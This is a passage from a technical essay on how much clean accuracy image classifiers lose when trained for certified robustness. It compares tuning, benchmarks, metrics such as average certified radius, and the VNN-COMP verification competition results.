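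The empirically robust model is the right comparison for someone who expects attacks and would otherwise use adversarial training. As with ordinary models, the seven-layer version is a weak example. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a larger network, adversarially trained without extra data, with 85.31% clean accuracy and 57.09% accuracy under attack. CC-Dist's clean accuracy is 30.1 points below that of this larger network and 23.5 points below that of the adversarially trained seven-layer network.

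The gap in clean accuracy between certified and uncertified models widens when both are trained with synthetic images. Without them, the SortNet with dropout has 53.38% clean accuracy, 31.9 points below the larger robust network. With them, the best SortNet has 54.75%, 38.9 points below the leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench, which used 300 million synthetic images and reaches 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy improved little beyond one million generated images, whereas earlier work on adversarial training had found gains of about 2.5 points between one million and 100 million.

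Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. When researchers tried another attack on one RobustBench defence, based on neural differential equations, its measured accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. A user who compares only clean accuracy would miss this risk, which is part of the reason for wanting a proof.

The comparison must also use the same specification for both models. The ten most robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's study were trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, while LipNeXt is certified against ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255. Those ten models average 77.94% clean accuracy, about 21 points more than LipNeXt, but because the specifications differ, this gap doesn't measure the accuracy lost to certification.

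### Choosing for a particular decision

A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method is better should compare models with the same architecture and training data. For a hospital that can train only on its own scans, the right comparison depends on why its data are limited. If privacy rules keep the scans inside the hospital, it can still download a pretrained network and adapt it. *Unleashing Foundation Vision Models* describes a method developed for scientific fields with little data, so a small dataset alone is no reason to leave pretrained models out of the comparison. The same-data comparison is fair if the hospital cannot use outside models, for example because it must account for every training image.

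A company choosing a classifier to deploy should compare the certified model with the best uncertified model it could run and license. The difference in accuracy is what the company would give up by choosing the certified model. This difference will change as uncertified models improve, even if the certified model stays the same, and it is weak evidence of whether certification inherently reduces accuracy.

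The ordinary seven-layer network is a poor baseline for that decision. The leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench is 2.4 points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and also withstands most attacks at 8/255. Comparing CC-Dist with the seven-layer network therefore understates the accuracy given up at that radius, because a user could have had the higher accuracy along with considerable robustness.

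## Why can a single pair of accuracy figures mislead?

The loss in clean accuracy that comes with a guarantee also depends on the settings of the certified training method, since each change of settings gives another pair of clean and certified accuracies. Researchers usually publish one pair per method, and most don't disclose how they chose it, as Kaulen and colleagues point out.

### One method at several prices

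One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in at least one. The Pareto front consists of the networks that no other network dominates. Kaulen and colleagues found the three networks below on the front of plain IBP for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The comparison model is the ordinary seven-layer network, which has 91.27% clean accuracy.

| Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Price in points |
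|---|---|---|
| 62.20 | 28.33 | 29.07 |
| 56.87 | 32.83 | 34.40 |
| 50.98 | 35.35 | 40.29 |

The method is the same in every row, yet the loss of clean accuracy varies by 11 points. If one paper published the bottom row and a later paper published the top row under a new name, clean accuracy would seem to have improved by 11 points, even though certified accuracy was 7 points lower and the trade-off curve between the two had not moved.

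The mistake is harder to spot when the methods differ. One SABR network at this radius has 54.93% clean and 34.96% certified accuracy. Compared with the middle IBP network, it is about 2 points worse on clean accuracy and 2 points better on certified accuracy, so we need more points from both fronts to tell which method is better. IBP also has a network with 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, so SABR is 2.3 points more accurate on clean images when both certify about 35%. At around 58% clean accuracy the two methods are roughly level, and above about 59% only IBP and CROWN-IBP have any networks on their fronts.

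### Searching for the whole front

In a 2026 ICML paper, Kaulen and colleagues searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. They gave each method 300 trials per benchmark, in three runs of 100 with different random seeds. Each trial trained one network with one combination of settings, such as the learning rate, the weight on the certified loss, and the training radius, which could be up to twice the radius tested.

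The first ten trials of a run use random settings. A program then fits a statistical model that predicts both accuracies for untried settings, with uncertainties, and tries the setting with the largest expected gain in area under the front. A network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy dominates a rectangle of area 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. A second network with 70% clean and 65% certified accuracy would add 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035.

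Complete verification of every trial would take too long, so the search used quick bounds. Kaulen and colleagues then ran a complete verifier on a selection of networks from the resulting front. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, the quick bounds ranked the networks almost as the complete verifier did (a rank correlation of 0.98). At 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed some good settings.

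The table compares Mao and colleagues' results with networks from the new fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | Mao and colleagues (%) | Retuned (%) | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 23.8 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 23.7 | 14.9 |
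| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 42.8 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 37.0 | 37.1 |
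| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 21.2 | 15.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 | 12.0 | 8.2 |

The retuned network dominates the earlier one in ten of the twelve rows. In nine of these, both clean and certified accuracy are higher, and in the other, IBP at 2/255, clean accuracy is higher and certified accuracy is unchanged. The exceptions are SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255. SABR's smaller loss of clean accuracy in that row is at least partly a move along the trade-off curve, since its certified accuracy fell by a point.

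SABR improved most on TinyImageNet, most likely because the new search could try much smaller sizes for the box SABR places around each attacked image. Mao and colleagues started from a published box size of 0.4 times the full radius, and their procedure could only increase it. The best values in the new search were 0.001 to 0.002 times the radius. The search's lower limit was 0.001, so better settings may lie outside its range.

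CROWN-IBP gained most at 2/255. The original publication reported 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy, while one of the retuned networks reaches 76.78% and 59.86%. Tuning doesn't explain the whole gain, because the original used a different network design and lacked some later improvements to training. The comparison with Mao and colleagues is closer, but they used a shortcut for computing the loss that Kaulen and colleagues left out on CIFAR-10 because it generally made results worse.

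The software itself seems to matter little. When Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP in their own code with its published settings for perturbations of 2/255, clean accuracy was 80.04%, compared with 80.11% in the original paper.

Drawing a useful curve may not require 300 trials. Kaulen and colleagues also took published MTL-IBP settings and varied only α, the weight on the interval loss, over 20 values. The full search did about as well as this sweep at 8/255 and somewhat better at 2/255. But the sweep depends on someone having already found good values for all the other settings.

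### How much progress survives equal tuning?

Kaulen and colleagues say in a summary written for the conference that earlier evaluations underestimated the older methods in particular. A new method's inventors have good reason to tune it well, and they often copy the results of older methods from earlier papers.

Mao and colleagues had already found this pattern on MNIST at radius 0.3. In the published results, IBP failed to certify 6.90% of the test images, and the best newer methods failed on 6.38%. After Mao and colleagues tuned every method in the same framework, the figures fell to 6.20% and 6.05%. IBP improved by 0.70 points, more than its original 0.52-point gap to the newer methods. Most of that improvement came from tuning, since IBP still failed on 6.82% of the images when run in the new code with its old settings.

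Earlier, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) found in *Adaptive Certified Training* that IBP came close to SABR once they tuned the weight on IBP's ordinary loss. However, they verified both with interval bounds, which favours IBP because SABR networks often need a stronger verifier.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, retuning shrinks MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in clean accuracy from 5.8 points to 3.2, or to 1.6 if IBP's certified accuracy is allowed to drop by 0.26 points. At 2/255, the newer methods keep most of their lead. Retuned MTL-IBP still beats retuned IBP by 10.7 points in clean accuracy and 8.6 points in certified accuracy.

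Retuning also makes the recent gains from distillation look smaller. On TinyImageNet, the distilled CC-Dist network is only 1.8 points more accurate on clean images than the retuned SABR network, which certifies nearly as many images. Another retuned SABR network, with 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, is better on both measures than the distilled AD-CERT network (40.06% and 28.19%). The comparison with CC-Dist somewhat favors SABR, because SABR's figures come from the best of hundreds of trials, while CC-Dist's are averages over six training runs.

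### When only one side gets the search

Poor tuning of the certified network exaggerates the accuracy lost to certification. On TinyImageNet, SABR's accuracy loss fell from 17.4 points to 5.9 with no change to the specification, the architecture or the comparison model, so about two-thirds of the apparent loss was avoidable.

But 5.9 points may understate the accuracy loss. The comparison model is still Mao and colleagues' ordinary network, with 47.96% clean accuracy, for which they list no tuning. SABR's settings came from a search of 300 attempts, which included a choice of three optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. If a similar search raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 3 points, the loss would be 8.9 points, about 50% larger.

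One result weakly suggests that the ordinary networks have room to improve. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network in the same benchmark reached 99.58% clean accuracy, slightly above the ordinary network's 99.50%. Robustness training rarely improves clean accuracy, so a well-tuned ordinary network should do at least as well. But the difference is only eight images and could be due to chance.

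To compare the two networks' accuracy fairly, researchers would give both the same number of trials. They would use the ordinary network's trials only to improve clean accuracy, since that network has no certified accuracy to trade off.

### Choosing settings on the test set

Researchers normally fit a model's weights on a training set, choose its settings on a separate validation set, and compute its final score on a test set. In certified training, many researchers skip the validation set and choose the settings that score best on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice "clearly problematic" but followed it in their main experiments so they could compare their results with earlier ones.

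The best score among many is partly luck. With 10,000 test images, a certified accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about half a point. If 300 equally good networks had independent errors of that size, the best would score about 1.4 points too high. The real bias is probably smaller, because certified networks tend to succeed and fail on the same images. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, all six certified methods succeeded on 4,311 CIFAR-10 photographs at 2/255, compared with about 507 expected if their errors were independent.

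Kaulen and colleagues then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training set held out for validation. At 2/255, the front chosen on the test set dominated the front chosen on the validation set for all four methods, and at 8/255 it did so almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images. Some of the difference could instead come from having only 40,000 images left for training.

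Choosing the best of many certified networks on the test set inflates the certified accuracy figure. The ordinary network was not selected this way, so the comparison underestimates the accuracy lost to certification.

### Random seeds and failed runs

Two training runs with identical settings also give different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. According to Mao and colleagues, papers in this field usually train with three random seeds and report only the best result. For IBP at 2/255, they measured a standard deviation of 0.68 points in certified accuracy between seeds, so the best of three runs would be about 0.6 points above the average.

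At 8/255, averaging over several seeds instead of using one changes the ranking of the methods. With a single seed, MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy in Mao and colleagues' benchmark (35.41%) and STAPS came fifth of six (35.11%). Averaged over three seeds, STAPS came first with 35.32% and MTL-IBP second with 35.23%. Neither ranking means much, since the standard deviations are about as large as the differences.

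Luck also affects the searched fronts, because Kaulen and colleagues trained each network only once during the search. One lucky or unlucky run could determine whether a setting made the front. When they retrained the chosen settings with three seeds, the averages of some dominated those of others. The largest standard deviation was about half a point, and they treat smaller differences as ties.

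Failed runs are easy to overlook. The search ignored any CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 with less than 60% clean or 40% certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues do not report how many of the 300 trials fell short. Ignoring these networks is reasonable when the goal is to find a method's best performance. But a developer who can do only a few training runs faces a different tradeoff, because some of those runs may produce nothing usable. For CROWN-IBP at 8/255, the area under the front was 0.143 after ten trials per run and 0.207 after a hundred.

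### Average certified radius

Research on randomized smoothing often reduces the results further, to a single number called the average certified radius. Smoothing gives each image its own certified radius, and the average is taken over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences. Ten of them adapted the underlying classifier and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius without doing better at every radius.

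Sun and colleagues proved that a useless classifier can score arbitrarily high on this measure. If there are K classes, a classifier that always answers with the most common one is right on at least 1/K of the images, and it gives all N noisy copies of every image the same label.

N matching answers don't prove that the probability of that label is 1. If the true probability were p, all N copies would agree with probability pᴺ. With an accepted error rate of q, the lowest value of p that the sample cannot rule out satisfies pᴺ = q, so p is q^(1/N). Putting this into the formula for the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), gives:

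> average certified radius ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(q^(1/N))

As N grows, q^(1/N) approaches 1, so Φ⁻¹(q^(1/N)) grows without limit. Choosing N larger than ln q / ln Φ(MK/σ) is enough to exceed any target M.

This growth is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 copies and error rate of one in a thousand, the program would score only about 0.38. The best trained classifier in Sun and colleagues' comparison scores 0.844, and matching it would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ copies of each image. The theorem is therefore not a practical danger on CIFAR-10, but with two equally common classes the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare the constant program with a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, and so gets every image right after the vote:

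| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, and the constant program stays ahead above 200 copies. At 100,000 copies it would score about 1.9, compared with 1.3 for the other program, although it is wrong on half of the images.

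The measure also increases far more with progress on easy images than on hard ones. With σ = 1, raising the share of correctly labeled noisy copies from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to an image's radius, the same amount as raising it from 0% to 76% on another image. An increase from 10% to 45% adds nothing, because an image has no certified radius until the network labels more than half of its noisy copies correctly.

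To test whether this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues built a training method that deliberately neglects hard images. Partway through training on CIFAR-10, the method discards every image whose noisy copies the network labels correctly less than 40% or 50% of the time. It then shows the network the easiest remaining images more often and searches for noise that still makes the network mislabel them. The table compares this method with ordinary training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the best earlier method by average certified radius.

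| Noise σ | Training images kept | Radius: noise only | Radius: CAT-RS | Radius: hard images discarded | Clean: noise only (%) | Clean: hard images discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 68.7 | 59.3 |
| 1.0 | 58% | 0.534 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 51.5 | 42.0 |

The method that discarded up to 42% of its training images achieved the highest average certified radius at every noise level. At σ = 1.0, its average radius was 58% higher than that of plain noise training, but its clean accuracy was 9.5 points lower. The loss of clean accuracy relative to any fixed comparison model was therefore 9.5 points larger, which the average radius does not measure. On ImageNet, a simplified version achieved between 85% and 97% of earlier methods' improvement in average radius over noise training.

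Discarding images was not the main cause of the lost accuracy. When Sun and colleagues used that step alone, clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points at σ = 1.0 but hardly changed at σ = 0.25. The search for misleading noise did more damage at the lower noise levels. Certified accuracy did improve at large radii. At σ = 1.0, it rose from 6.0% to 20.6% at radius 2.0 but stayed at 36.5% at radius 0.5. Someone who needs a large radius might reasonably accept that trade-off, but the average doesn't show it.

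Combining the average radius with clean accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Nurlanov and colleagues proposed multiplying clean accuracy by a rescaled average radius and taking the square root. Under this formula, a model with 80% accuracy and an average radius of 0.2 gets the same score as one with 40% accuracy and an average radius of 0.4.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) suggests comparing methods at the same clean accuracy. Earlier papers compared them at the same noise level, which is a poor basis for comparison because the best level differs between methods. For one CIFAR-10 classifier trained at σ = 1.0, reducing the noise to 0.8 at test time raised clean accuracy from 45.9% to 47.0% and average certified radius from 0.492 to 0.531.

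Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, with σ chosen separately for each one. When the number of noisy copies may vary, they suggest also publishing the whole distribution of p_A, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, estimated from a large sample. A user can then calculate the certified accuracy for any radius and number of copies without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, only 100 copies and an error rate of one in a hundred requires p_A to be at least 0.81. In Sun and colleagues' own network, 31.6% of test images meet that condition, so that is the expected certified accuracy.

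At a given noise level, one network is better than another under every budget only if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its images has a p_A above that threshold. In many pairs, neither network meets this condition. Plain noise training does best at thresholds up to about 0.65, and the network with the highest average certified radius does best only near 1.

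## How do easy datasets and easy properties hide the cost?

On MNIST, a small drop in accuracy can hide a large relative increase in errors. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the most accurate certified network that Mao and colleagues trained classifies 99.18% of the unaltered test digits correctly, 0.32 percentage points below the ordinary network. It misclassifies 82 of the 10,000 digits, 64% more than the 50 that the ordinary network misclassifies.

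### Points, error ratios and odds

The table shows MTL-IBP's results on all five benchmarks in three units. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong one. The ordinary network's odds are 199 to 1 on MNIST and about 10 to 1 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and radius (ℓ∞) | Ordinary errors (%) | Certified errors (%) | Price in points | Errors multiplied by | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
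| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 2.52 | 2.54 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 52.04 | 64.03 | 11.99 | 1.23 | 1.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.73 | 21.18 | 12.45 | 2.43 | 2.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8.73 | 45.72 | 36.99 | 5.24 | 8.81 |

How the datasets rank depends on whether the loss is measured in accuracy points or by the factor by which errors grow. MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3 loses one-sixteenth as many points as CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but its errors grow by a slightly larger factor. TinyImageNet loses 12 points, yet its errors grow by the smallest factor of all.

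When accuracy is near 100%, the same proportional drop in the odds of a right answer lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points. Halving the odds lowers accuracy by half a point on MNIST, 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on TinyImageNet. An ordinary network with 99.5% accuracy has so few borderline cases that even a severe restriction turns few right answers into wrong ones.

Error ratios have the opposite fault. The ordinary TinyImageNet network mislabels 52% of the photographs, so certified training could not double its errors, whereas on MNIST they could grow 200-fold. Odds treat both ends of the scale alike, and certified training raises the odds of an error by the same factor on TinyImageNet at 1/255 as on MNIST at 0.1.

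Error ratios are also unstable when errors are rare. Switching the comparison model to the benchmark's best adversarially trained MNIST network, which makes 42 mistakes, changes the accuracy gap by less than a tenth of a percentage point but raises the error ratio from 1.64 to 1.95.

The right unit depends on how much harm each mistake does. If every mistake does the same harm, points are the natural choice because they count the extra mistakes, which number 32 per 10,000 images on MNIST at 0.1 and 1,199 on TinyImageNet. A bank that employs people to correct misread cheques might care more about the ratio, which gives the growth in their workload. Readers can calculate all three units from the two accuracies, but they can't recover the accuracies from a single difference or ratio.

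Methods are also hard to tell apart on a nearly solved dataset. On MNIST at 0.1, all six certified methods succeeded on 9,743 digits and all six failed on 93, so every difference in their certified accuracy comes from the other 164. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the methods' results differed on 3,339 photographs.

At radius 0.3, a five-layer network trained with IBP failed on 771 digits and a seven-layer one failed on 620. Both failed on 526 of the same digits, compared with about 48 if their failures had been independent. The shared failures therefore seem to come from the images themselves.

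Kaulen and colleagues found similar results after retuning the methods at radius 0.3. IBP reached 98.52% clean and 94.00% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 98.66% and 93.73%. They suspect that IBP-based training has reached a limit on this benchmark and urge caution about reported gains. Someone who tested only on MNIST would conclude that the newer methods barely improve on IBP, but MTL-IBP far outperforms IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255.

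### What makes a robustness property hard

The size of a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. MNIST's larger radius, 0.3, is about 76 of the 255 brightness steps. That is nearly ten times the larger CIFAR-10 radius, yet the loss is less than a point, compared with 37 on CIFAR-10. Most pixels in MNIST are close to pure black or pure white. A change of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, and a network that first rounds every pixel to black or white would undo both changes. Colour photographs contain many intermediate values, so rounding would destroy much of the picture.

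The norm matters as much as the number attached to it. The ℓ∞ specification at 2/255 covers a box around a CIFAR-10 photograph. At the corners of this box, all 3,072 values have changed by the full 2 steps, which gives the ℓ2 distance of 0.43 used earlier:

> √3072 × 2/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.00784 ≈ 0.43

Research on Lipschitz networks commonly uses an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The corners of the box are three times that far from the photograph, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. It also misses most of the rest of the box, since a random point in it is typically 0.25 from the photograph. But the ℓ2 guarantee does cover some changes that the box excludes, such as 36 steps in a single value or 18 steps in each of four values.

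Neither guarantee contains the other, so comparing their radii doesn't show which is stronger. On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues loses 6 points of clean accuracy for an ℓ2 guarantee at 36/255, while MTL-IBP loses 12 for an ℓ∞ guarantee at 2/255. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 111/255 to cover the whole ℓ∞ box, slightly more than the largest radius in the usual tests, 108/255. The smaller LipNeXt certifies 45.9% of the photographs at 108/255, compared with 64.41% for MTL-IBP at 2/255. The ℓ2 requirement at 108/255 is much harder to meet, because it covers nearly all of the box and also allows one value to change by 108 steps.

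Input dimension has opposite effects under the two norms. TinyImageNet photographs have four times as many colour values as CIFAR-10 photographs, so the corners of an ℓ∞ box of radius 1/255 are 0.43 from the image in ℓ2 distance, the same as for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP loses about 12 points in both cases, but the match is probably a coincidence. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the corners are 2.8 away and the loss is a third of a point.

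A fixed ℓ2 radius, by contrast, allows less change per value when the change is spread evenly over a larger image. A radius of 36/255 allows every value to change by 0.65 steps in a CIFAR-10 photograph but only 0.09 steps in a full-size ImageNet photograph. LipNeXt still does far worse on ImageNet, so something other than the size of the permitted change must make ImageNet hard.

One likely reason is the number of classes. Hu and colleagues compare the predicted class with every other class, and the closest one determines the certified radius. With more classes, at least one is more likely to be close. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, but they fall into 100 classes instead of 10. At a radius of 36/255, the larger LipNeXt certifies 86% of the images it labels correctly on CIFAR-10 and 77% of those on CIFAR-100. At 108/255, the shares are 51% and 39%.

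The pattern is similar on ImageNet. A billion-parameter LipNeXt model reaches 51.7% clean accuracy and 30.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1 on a subset of 400 classes, and 40.2% and 21.1% on all 1,000. These comparisons don't isolate the number of classes, because CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training photographs per class as CIFAR-10, and its classes are more alike.

### Small control networks

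Some of the best-known verified networks have very few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the situation, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, with the lowest score being the best. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. By comparison, the seven-layer image classifier of Mao and colleagues has more than ten million parameters.

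Researchers check these networks against ten properties. One is, roughly, that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a property covers a region of situations, so it is broader than robustness around one photograph. But the networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the region into small pieces and check each one. Halving the range of every input gives 32 pieces. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the same step would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces, a 925-digit number.

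Researchers can often verify a small control network without certified training. When the proof succeeds, the certified network is the same as the uncertified one, so no performance is lost. The proof does take computing time. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. When a property fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, and someone has to retrain the network or override its output. The competition does not measure how much that repair reduces performance.

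### What the verification competition measures

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest between verification programs. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The score doesn't depend on the networks' accuracy, so a program could earn full marks on networks too inaccurate to be useful.

In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. This rate is not an estimate of how often verification works in general, because the main track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and teams have some reason to prefer problems their own programs can handle. Under the same rule, the main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*)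 and 24 in 2026, so a change in the success rate between the two years would partly reflect a change of problems.

The people who propose the benchmarks also select the individual problems, and they do so in different ways:

- For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the photographs that a quick method could already certify, and kept a small share with known counterexamples.
- For a benchmark of vision transformers, they removed both the easy proofs and the photographs on which an attack succeeded.
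- For a benchmark of certified image classifiers, they deliberately drew 30% of the problems from those that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the full test sets, such problems made up only 5%.

Even with this filtering, many of the problems were easy. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs a standard attack, computes some bounds if the attack fails, and then stops. It settled 1,551 problems, or 46%. Its author entered it partly to identify benchmarks so easy that they no longer separate good verifiers from simple ones.

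Some properties are easy to certify because they cover only small changes to the input. One benchmark uses images of an indoor scene, each with 5,376 values, but the only change it permits is a tiny camera movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. A robot's camera would move much further in ordinary use.

A benchmark's choice of network can also hide the loss of capability from certification. Because transformers are hard to verify, the transformer benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers and three attention heads. These networks label about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, about 30 points below the ordinary seven-layer network. Part of that gap comes from robust training, but much of it probably comes from shrinking the networks until a verifier could handle them. The success rate on this benchmark doesn't measure that lost accuracy.

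A property that is hard to prove isn't necessarily demanding either. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network so that more of its neurons are on for some permitted inputs and off for others. The new network computes the same function, so it has the same accuracy and satisfies the same properties, but the proofs take longer.

The competition does provide some direct evidence about accuracy, in its benchmark of certified image classifiers. The benchmark's newest seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 reaches 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy, which narrows the gap in clean accuracy with Mao and colleagues' ordinary network to 7.7 points. At 8/255, clean accuracy is 57.19% and the gap is still 34.1 points. A wider network at 2/255 has higher clean accuracy, at 85.37%, but only 60.28% certified accuracy. The verifier timed out on 14% of the photographs for that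 network and on 7% for the narrower one, so the wider network may well be more robust.

### How often does the uncertified model already comply?

A simple measure of a property's difficulty is the share of cases in which the uncertified model violates it. If that share is tiny, the guarantee requires little that the model wasn't already doing.

For some properties, guaranteeing compliance need not lower accuracy by more than the rate at which the original network violates the property. Suppose a rule forbids certain outputs in certain situations, and a network obeys it in 99.9% of cases. A filter can replace each forbidden output with the best permitted one. The filtered system always obeys the rule and differs from the original in only 0.1% of cases, so we know before measuring its accuracy that it can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

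Enforcing a property may not reduce a network's capability, even if the network often violates it. For example, a network that predicts how long a machine part will last might often give negative numbers. Replacing them with zero would satisfy the rule that lifetimes are never negative and make the predictions more accurate.

Robustness has no such simple filter, because changing the answer near one photograph can move the decision boundary closer to another. The benchmark of Mao and colleagues allows a rough test of whether the measure works for robustness. They list no attack results for ordinary networks, so the comparison model is the adversarially trained one. The second column shows how many of its correct answers stay correct under attack, and the last two columns compare it with MTL-IBP.

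| Dataset and radius (ℓ∞) | Correct answers that survive attack (%) | Price in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.29 | 1.55 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.4 | 0.69 | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.7 | 9.85 | 1.87 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 70.9 | 10.81 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.6 | 24.43 | 2.15 |

The capability loss in points grows at every step as compliance falls. The order is the same with EDAC, the newer adversarial training method in the benchmark. But if the loss is measured as an error ratio, its rank correlation with compliance is zero.

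Part of the pattern in points could therefore come from the datasets. Easy images tend to survive attacks, and they also leave little accuracy to lose. Comparing two radii on the same dataset avoids this problem. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger radius lowers compliance and increases the accuracy loss in both units. Two pairs are not much evidence, but they suggest the measure works better for comparing properties on one task than for comparing tasks.

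The choice of comparison model also matters. Ordinary image classifiers would probably fail on most photographs at both CIFAR-10 radii, so their violation rate would be little help in judging which radius is harder. The competition's problems cannot provide a violation rate either, because the share with counterexamples depends on how the designers filtered the problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 1,182 of them, about a third. In one synthetic benchmark, half of the properties are false by design.

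### Rare violations

This measure's main weakness is that it counts all violations equally. Suppose a collision-avoidance network gives bad advice only when each of its five inputs falls in a particular window that covers 1% of its range. These situations make up one ten-billionth of the possibilities, so a tester who tried a million random situations would have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding one. Yet if they occur just before a collision, they matter more than all the others.

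The result also depends on which cases the tester counts. Aircraft spend almost all their time far from each other, so nearly any network would have a low violation rate for a rule about head-on approaches if the tester averaged over all flying time. The rate during head-on approaches is more useful, and it could still be high.

Attacks find violations far more efficiently than random sampling, but they miss some, so a violation rate based on them is only a lower bound. SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, includes networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, in order to catch verifiers that report false proofs.

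Proofs are especially useful when violations are too rare for tests to find. Three million random trials without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in a million, so a system that makes a million decisions a day could still fail daily. If a verifier can prove the property for the existing network, the proof rules out those failures with no loss of performance. But that doesn't indicate how much performance would be lost by enforcing a constraint that the network often violates.

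## How much reward does a safety guarantee cost in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A delivery robot might earn a point per parcel, and a safety constraint might keep it from running into people. The capability lost to the constraint is the difference in reward between the constrained agent and an unconstrained one. Many methods limit only the average harm and usually come with no proof about the trained agent. Shields, which block individual unsafe actions, can give guarantees for every run, but only if their model of the environment is right.

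### Limits on average cost

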